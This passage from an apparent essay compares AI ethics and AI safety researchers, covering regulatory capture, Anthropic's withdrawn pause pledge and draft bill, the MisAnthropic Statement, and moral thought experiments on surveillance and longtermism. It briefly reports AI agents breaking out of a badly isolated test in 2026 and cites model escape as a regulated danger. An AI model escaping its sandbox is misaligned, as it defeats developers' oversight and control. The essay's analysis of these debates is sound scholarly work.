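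In their view, talk of AGI makes all this seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to wait. They think the people most vocal about existential risk have helped the industry as much as anybody, because warnings about a supremely capable machine make investors and ministers believe in one. They therefore want a "zero trust" policy, with clear bans on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage of an AI system's life, and no company left to evaluate itself. They see organised workers as the surest way to get this policy.

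This disagreement is the best case so far for the persistence claim, because most of it would remain even if both sides shared a forecast. A company that may soon build superintelligence has more power than one with an unreliable chatbot, so someone at AI Now who came to accept the 10 per cent forecast might well distrust the companies more.

Other parts of *Artificial Power* depend on forecasts that have held up less well. It describes the industry as a bubble with no profitable uses in sight, and gives Anthropic's value as $61.5 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that in November 2026 Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. There could still be a bubble, and the company's value soon fell towards $1 trillion. But whether the companies are strong or fragile matters for policy, because governments can wait for a fragile company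 to fail, whereas waiting could be disastrous if the company is close to building something that nobody can control. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge some of this tension when they call the industry's power both entrenched and "vastly inflated".

### Who benefits from the warnings?

Critics have long suspected that companies talk about catastrophe to capture their regulators. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that the rules Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

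People with very different politics make the same charge. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Others suspect that the warnings are aimed at investors. Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares, and observers linked the two, according to Fudan University (2026).

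The usual reply is that companies have often fought safety laws, which they would be unlikely to do if they secretly wanted them. In 2025 technology executives and investors put more than $100 million into a political fund to support AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. The Center's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* describes a new push late that year for a federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic did support SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models. But that law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep out start-ups. Amodei is still asking lawmakers for regulation, which he would not need to do if his company had captured Congress, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*,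 describes a chilly reception.

This reply is good against the claim that companies want strict rules to burden their rivals. It doesn't help against another form of capture, in which a company weakens the rules that would bind it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico obtained in October 2026, illustrates the difference. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

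- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
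- The bill would override some state AI laws.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the bill, which they thought would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft turned ideas the company had been promoting for months into a bill and did not include everything it wanted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill you circulate is what you are asking for.

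Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that are too strict, while safety advocates accuse it of seeking rules that are too weak. Both could be partly right, since a company may want rules that demand a lot of paperwork from everyone but set a high bar for ordering any company to stop. An ethics researcher would also object that none of the three listed dangers includes discrimination or surveillance. People can find out which kind of capture is going on from drafts, lobbying records and votes, but not from agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

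### Three questions about trust

People who say they don't trust AI developers may be making a plainly factual prediction that developers will break their promises. Two other reasons for distrust are not plainly factual. People may believe that developers have no right to make decisions about the risk, however well they behave, or they may hold a theory that the companies themselves are the main cause of harm.

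In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to do so unilaterally, arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as a promise of caution only when Anthropic is in the lead, and complains that it contains no check a model must pass before release. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a departing researcher criticised the company in September, Anthropic cited the same policy as evidence of its care.

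Anthropic's reason may be good. But its competitors were the obvious obstacle to a pause from the start, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. The withdrawal is therefore fairly strong evidence that companies do not keep such promises when they face competition. It is weaker evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic changed its policy publicly rather than breaking it in secret.

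Military work is a second case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

Some evidence points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws and had listed nine complaints against Anthropic. Amodei lists costly decisions the company has made, including strong safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He also admits to some mistakes and writes that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society", which is close to what AI Now believes.

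Both communities can examine this record, and it should bring their predictions closer together. It would probably do so by making safety researchers more suspicious, since ethics researchers were less trusting to begin with.

A perfect record of kept promises would not give a developer the right to decide, just as a surgeon who is certain to operate well still needs the patient's consent. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, raised the issue in the title of their article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that the technical agenda then dominating AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach treats an AI system's risks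 as part of the wider social system around it.

That November, Lazar helped run a Stanford workshop that brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). An account by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, but it doesn't settle what role they should play. The participants wondered what would let people challenge the rules that companies train into their models, as citizens can challenge a constitution in court or by civil disobedience.

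A forecast alone doesn't settle who should decide what to do about the risk. A higher risk makes consent more pressing, because more people have more to lose, but someone who expects a catastrophe by 2032 may be willing to let a few experts decide quickly.

Theories about the cause of harm are harder to classify. Many safety researchers locate the danger in the machine, which may pursue goals that nobody intended. The 2023 essay on three factions cites the science-fiction author Ted Chiang's view that fear of AI is really fear of uncontrolled capitalism, and that the machine that destroys everything to make paperclips is a caricature of a start-up's business plan. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected to making "safe AI" the basis of policy at all, even though Kamala Harris had just defined the term broadly enough to cover threats to individuals and communities.

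Often both causes are real. Both were needed for AI agents to break out of a badly isolated test in the summer of 2026. Investigators can establish what would have happened if the test had been properly isolated, but which cause counts as the "root" depends partly on which one people think they can change and whom they want to hold responsible.

### Safety researchers against Anthropic

Safety researchers don't agree about developers either. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that humans could lose control of self-improving AI and that it could make a few people too powerful, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". In 2023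 the same centre hosted the one-sentence statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.

Over a thousand people had signed the new statement within a week, and the website displays 92 of their names. The displayed names include leading figures in AI safety, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Stephen Casper and the heads of several PauseAI groups. Geoffrey Irving of the alignment organisation Resolution and Thomas Dietterich, who had declined to answer the extinction survey, are also listed. The list also includes people closer to the ethics community, such as the surveillance scholar Simone Browne, the fierce longtermism critic Émile Torres, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the 2023 essay had named as a campaigner on AI ethics. Gebru and Bender are not on the displayed list.

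Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed as well. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). This is another incompletely theorised agreement, and a thin one, because the signatories agree on what to reject but propose no law or policy to replace it.

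Many other safety researchers work at Anthropic or alongside it. They justify this with what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that it can be safe and succeed, and so raises the standard for everyone. He thinks this works much better if the careful company is at the frontier. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access much like an employee's, according to its announcement *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

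*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an opposite view from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, blamed the company's race to get there first on its belief that it is the only responsible laboratory, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026).

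A simple calculation shows how people who share a forecast can end up on opposite sides of this. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2032. Half the time Anthropic is first, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and half the time a less careful rival is first, with a 20 per cent risk. The overall risk is

0.6 × (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20%) = 9%.

If Anthropic dropped out, a rival would always be first, and the risk would be 20 per cent of the remaining chance of superintelligence. At a 45 per cent chance, that risk is 9 per cent, the same as if Anthropic stayed. Dropping out is therefore safer if it slows the field enough to bring the chance below 45 per cent, and more dangerous if the chance stays above 45 per cent. This calculation leaves out any good example Anthropic sets for its rivals, which would favour staying. Nobody knows any of these figures,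 but the dispute over them is about facts.

Mowshowitz adds that people's opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard they think alignment is. A careful, well-run laboratory may be enough if alignment is difficult but solvable with the company's methods, but if it is much harder than that, even the most careful company in the race is not careful enough.

Soares, one of the safety community's best-known pessimists, goes beyond predictions to raise a question about legitimacy. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everybody's life "if you think you can do the job safer than the competition". He has no confident answer, but thinks that anybody who takes this on must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

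Trust therefore seems unlikely to be the root of the divide between the two communities. If it were, ethics researchers would distrust the developers and safety researchers would trust them, but the sharpest public fight over trust in 2026 was among safety researchers. Shared distrust has also done little so far to reconcile the communities, since few of the 92 names are from the ethics community.

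Even where both communities now withhold trust, they may still differ in what it would take to earn it. Calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" seems to imply that there could be a safe one, and many of its safety critics might accept a developer that kept its pledges and submitted to outside control. Brennan and colleagues, however, think no company's goodwill is a sound basis for policy.

### Would public ownership help?

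People who distrust private companies with AI might see a publicly owned developer as the answer. The 2023 essay on three factions proposed an "A.I. public option", modeled on public health insurance, to compete with the companies and give people fairer access to the technology. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* mentions one milder version, in which OpenAI might voluntarily give shares to the government.

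Public ownership would deal best with the profit motive. A public laboratory would have no share price to protect, and voters could remove the politicians responsible for it. That would give it a better claim to legitimacy than Anthropic has, at least in its own country. A Kenyan has no vote in an American election, but an uncontrolled American system would endanger both countries.

A government's promises might be no safer. Governments race too, particularly against each other, and Britain changed the remit of its AI safety institute within a year and a half of founding it. A safety researcher who thinks alignment is unsolved would also point out that a machine with the wrong goals is just as dangerous when a government runs it.

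AI Now would be hard to persuade that a public developer is the answer. Brennan and colleagues see how companies profit when governments spend taxpayers' money on "public-interest AI", but not how anybody else does. A public developer would probably have to rent its computing from the same few firms. Brennan and colleagues also count governments among the users of AI they fear most, in policing, immigration and war. Gebru, who in her 2026 interviews preferred many small models built by small organisations, would have similar reasons to object. Such critics think the public should decide whether anybody needs to build such a system before deciding who should own it.

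## Do the two communities count the same things as harm?

Excluding people from the decision about whether to build a dangerous machine may harm them even if the company chooses well, and no forecast about AI is relevant to that kind of harm. If ethics researchers count harms that safety researchers overlook, or weigh the same harms differently, part of the divide could remain even if both groups agreed completely about what AI will do.

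### Catastrophe and bias

*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, with Serena Oduro of Data & Society) argues that the definition of AI safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that the modern West mistakes one kind of person, the white middle-class man, for humanity as a whole. On this view, extinction counts as a catastrophe because it would kill him too, while harm that falls mainly on Black people is treated as a question of fairness, even when it ruins many lives.

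Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the yearly total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none mentioned Black communities.

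The definitions explain some of this gap. The model had to put each paper in exactly one class. Silva defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper about a chatbot's racism would therefore usually count as ethics, whoever wrote it. The evidence about companies is harder to attribute to definitions. The leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most have none for discrimination. Silva names NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions.

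Max Tegmark gave a common defence of these priorities in 2023, when he said that once everybody is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Few ethics researchers would deny this, but it shows only that extinction is worse than biased policing if both happen. It doesn't settle how to compare an injustice that is certain with a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

Safety researchers, too, count harms other than death. The best-known survey of extinction risk also asked about permanent disempowerment. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) worry about a dictator who uses superintelligence to rule the world, perhaps with a very large population, for as long as civilisation lasts. Such a dictator would deprive everyone of a say in decisions that affect them. Ethics researchers object to the same loss on a small scale, when people cannot challenge an automated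 decision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that this concern, known as lack of recourse, is mostly exclusive to ethics papers.

An automated parole system might be exactly as accurate as the judges it replaced but give no reasons and hear no appeals. Someone who judges only by results would see no loss, while someone who thinks prisoners should be able to challenge decisions about them would see a serious one. The two could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about this. The difference need not divide the communities, though, because anyone who fears humanity losing control of its future has an obvious reason to object when a prisoner loses control of theirs.

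### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to bring both communities' worries into one account of existential risk. The familiar "decisive" hypothesis is that a superintelligent machine causes an abrupt catastrophe. The "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken societies over the years, until one more shock causes a collapse from which they can't recover. Climate change builds up similarly, since no single emission does much damage.

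Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into homes through networked refrigerators, governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this threatens humanity by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots break out among people who have stopped trusting the news, and governments, too busy with their own crises to cooperate, drift into wars.

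The two hypotheses call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative catastrophe, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

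One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed. Tighter connection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody would recover from it. An accumulative catastrophe therefore seems more plausible than accumulative extinction, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version of the hypothesis.

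If the hypothesis is right, an ethics researcher could think an existential catastrophe quite likely without believing in superintelligence, and a safety researcher would have a reason to work on surveillance without any change of values. But on this argument surveillance matters because it may help to bring civilisation down, which gives no reason to worry about a wrongful arrest that does not weaken civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. Whether present harms compound in this way is a factual question, but how much they would matter if they did not is a moral one.

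### A surveillance case

Suppose a government can scan everyone's conversations with AI systems for signs that someone is making a biological weapon, and everyone agrees on the effects. The scanning lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which averts about 820,000 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive. It also wrongly flags 50,000 people, 40,000 of them from an ethnic minority of 20 million. Those flagged lose jobs and get visits from the police. Suppose also that a wrongful flag is a tenth as bad as a death.

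A simple sum favours scanning, since the wrongful flags are as bad as 5,000 deaths and the benefit is 164 times as large. The result would reverse only if a single wrongful flag were worse than 16 deaths.

Giving extra weight to the worst off makes little difference. Scanning averts 2,000 expected deaths among the minority but does them harm equal to 4,000 deaths, a net loss equal to 2,000 deaths. Everybody else gains the equivalent of 817,000 lives, so the minority's loss would have to count about 400 times as much as other people's gains to outweigh them. Many of the people who gain are also very badly off, so the same principle gives their gains extra weight too.

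A rule against wronging identifiable people forbids the scanning, because the scanning burdens innocent people to protect everyone else. A larger benefit does not change this unless the rule has an exception for very high stakes.

| Way of judging | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Scan | A wrongful flag being worse than 16 deaths |
| Extra weight for the worst off | Scan | Counting the minority's losses about 400 times as much as other people's gains |
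| Rule against wronging identifiable people | Do not scan | A design that wrongs nobody, or an exception for very high stakes |

Bristow and colleagues contrast utilitarian safety research with ethics research that puts the worst off first or aims at equality, but in this case putting the worst off first leads to the same verdict as utilitarianism. The disagreement comes from the belief that nobody may do certain things to people, even to achieve a better total, or from a stricter egalitarianism that forbids making a disadvantaged group worse off to benefit others.

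The government knows which group most of the 50,000 will come from, even if, as a defender of the scanning could point out, nobody knows in advance who they will be. Each member of the minority faces a 1 in 500 chance of being wrongly flagged in return for a 1 in 10,000 improvement in their chance of survival. If a flag is a tenth as bad as a death, the expected harm to them is twice the expected benefit, so they have good reason to refuse the scanning even though everyone else has good reason to accept it.

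In practice, an opponent would probably first ask for a better system, such as one in which a trained person reviews each flag before it reaches the police. Whether that system would protect people just as well is a factual question. But if no better system exists, the remaining disagreement is moral, and agreement about AI would not resolve it.

### People who do not exist yet

The scanning case counted only people who are alive. Greaves and MacAskill argue for "strong longtermism", which holds that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose, what matters most is the effect on the far future, roughly a century away and beyond. Their argument is mostly arithmetic:

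1. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.
2. There is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next hundred years.
3. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes, so it would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. A donation of $100 is a ten-millionth of this and lowers the risk by one in a trillion.
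4. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, around 100 trillion people are still to come. The $100 is then worth 100 lives, or 4,000 times what it achieves when spent on nets.

The 100 trillion is their most cautious figure. Their main estimate, which allows for settling space and for conscious computers, is ten billion times larger.

If only the people alive now count, and the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill them, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the nets save. Safety work saves more lives per dollar than the nets once the risk is above about 0.3 per cent.

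Two donors who disagree about future people would therefore reach different conclusions if they both put the risk at 0.1 per cent, but not if they both put it at 5 per cent and expected the catastrophe soon. This assumes that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes, a guess Greaves and MacAskill made when the field's largest funder spent under $30 million a year on it. That funder now spends far more, so the next billion will probably achieve less.

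Greaves and MacAskill think people can accept their conclusion without being utilitarians. They argue that it largely holds even if we give priority to the worse off. They also argue that people ought to choose one of the best options available when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. For example, most people think lying is wrong but would lie to a murderer to save a friend.

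Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, objects to adding up harms across people. Many philosophers think that no number of headaches can outweigh one death, though ten severe disabilities may. In Heikkinen's example, Lisa has $1 million for medical care. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and help at least a million people. Someone who thinks minor ailments can never outweigh a death will tell her to save the life, however many people the foundation would help.

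Lisa's example doesn't apply directly to extinction, because she is choosing between a death and minor ailments, whereas extinction would kill people. But Heikkinen argues that the same conflict arises in cases involving risk, and a donation to AI safety improves each person's chances only minusculely. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would have excused any Briton from fighting in the Second World War, since one person's decision to fight would have made almost no difference to any other particular person, and yet some people in that position ought to have fought. A possible weakness, they concede in a footnote, is that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which critics often accuse AI safety of doing.

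Counting future people also changes the scanning case. If there are 100 trillion of them, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 10 billion lives, so giving the minority any plausible extra weight would not change the result. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view justifies atrocities. They think the most serious moral rules are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit. These claims rule out the guillotine, but it is much less clear that they rule out 50,000 wrongful flags.

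### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think longtermism belongs to a larger family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four broadly look forward to technology that would let people outgrow their biological limits. Gebru and Torres coined the word while Torres was curating a series on twenty-first-century eugenics for a news site, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

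In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR introduces its paper tracing the values behind much of the push for AGI to Anglo-American eugenics. According to Silva's summary, the movements that hold these values inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ, and they pair a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse that makes people want to build the technology first instead of leaving it alone. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that the paper objects to the idea of a "safe" system whose uses nobody has defined. A safety researcher could accept that objection without accepting the claims about eugenics.

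Torres's separate moral complaint is that, for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people who would never be born, rather than the 8 billion deaths, and that this reasoning allows harm to people alive now. The claim about the unborn is a fair account of total utilitarianism, which values a future by the sum of everyone's well-being in it. But Greaves and MacAskill make an exception for serious moral rules, which is supposed to prevent the reasoning from allowing such harm.

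The argument from the ideas' history is weaker. An idea with ugly origins can still be true, although those origins are a good reason to check whom it leaves out. The writer Ozy Brennan adds, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, that the label lumps together people who share some assumptions but want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Andreessen has embraced the label, according to an essay in Prospect that supports the critique.

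Ozy Brennan also points out that it is hard to justify much climate policy without caring about people who don't exist yet, and concludes that "the real disagreement between Torres and longtermists is about factual matters". In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years. This is a strong form of the convergence claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is sceptical about existential risk from AI, argues that doubts about this risk would make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive, since many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century.

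Ozy Brennan seems right about people who expect a large danger soon, but goes too far in saying that the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". The philosophy decides the matter for the donor who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, and Häggström and Bostrom disagree about it even though both take the danger seriously. The essay in Prospect makes a different argument, which is compatible with caring about future people. It says that people tend to be worse at solving problems further from their own experience, as many failures in foreign aid suggest. That is a factual reason to start with the harms of systems already in use, some of which would also affect people in the future.

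### Wrongs and accidents

The communities may also differ over responsibility. In the stereotypes that Bristow and colleagues describe, ethics researchers think developers have a great deal of control over the effects of AI and should answer for them, while safety researchers see the future as partly the product of geopolitics and economic competition, which no individual controls. Bristow and colleagues distrust these stereotypes but think they reflect a real difference over responsibility.

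Somebody who sees AI harms mainly as wrongs may think the victims have a stronger claim than people who might one day die in an accident. A family bankrupted by a faulty fraud detector can demand that the people who sold and used it stop and pay compensation. But that does not show that a foundation with no part in the affair should give its next grant to this family instead of someone in greater danger.

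An AI catastrophe might not be an accident in the relevant sense either. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if the car hits nobody. Developers who believe their product has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and build it anyway, wrong all of humanity in the same way. Agreeing on a forecast could therefore bring the communities closer on this point, because the more risk developers knowingly take, the more their conduct looks like the wrongdoing that ethics researchers already condemn. The two sides could still disagree about whether one company could prevent anything by stopping, but that is mostly a factual question.

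Some of the moral difference would remain. A welfare office that uses the faulty fraud detector has to stop, even if its money would save more lives elsewhere, because its duty to end a wrong it is committing doesn't depend on how doing so ranks against other good causes.

### Who believes what?

Most of the evidence about the two communities' values is indirect. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) suggests that researchers may have divided partly over whether people owe more to those alive today and whether to put the worst off first. But it also says that much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether AI will advance quickly. Kasirzadeh suspects that part of the split comes from worldviews such as effective altruism and longtermism, which some people who work on ethical risks find problematic or irrelevant. These are informed suggestions, and Kasirzadeh's appears only in a footnote.

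Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that words for injustice and racial disparity were distinctive of ethics papers, while words for catastrophic risk were distinctive of safety papers. Different forecasts could explain this pattern as well as different values could, so counting what people publish doesn't show whether the two communities disagree about what counts as harm.

A better clue from the same research is that papers engaging with the other field discuss morality unusually often. Moral reasoning features in 10 of the 32 papers that openly reject the other field's framing and 18 of the 59 that look for joint work. That is about 31 per cent of each group, compared with 10 per cent of papers that don't engage with the other field. But much of this discussion concerns whose values an AI system should follow. Some of the papers that reject the other field's framing, for example, doubt that anyone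 can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target for alignment. This is another form of the objection to adding people up, but it leaves open whom the researchers themselves would help first.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against assuming that all safety researchers are committed longtermists or that ethics researchers detest utilitarianism. They leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to determine, through fieldwork, whether the two communities' moral outlooks can be reconciled.

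One argument against a deep moral divide is that nearly everybody in both communities would count human extinction among the worst things that could happen, and would be sorry to see an innocent person arrested. Many people who worry about AI are also not consistent utilitarians. Ozy Brennan describes some who accept the case for AI risk but deny that a huge population of worse-off people could be better than a small, happy one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics but also give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

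This reply shows that the communities share many aims, but people with the same aims can disagree about what to give up for them. Many policies would never expose such a disagreement. A law that makes companies report dangerous incidents wrongs no minority, so utilitarians and defenders of individual rights can both support it. Scanning private conversations for signs of weapons research could expose the disagreement, because someone has to decide how many innocent people the police may investigate for a given reduction in risk. Asking members of both communities for that number would reveal more about their values than asking whether they care about extinction or bias.
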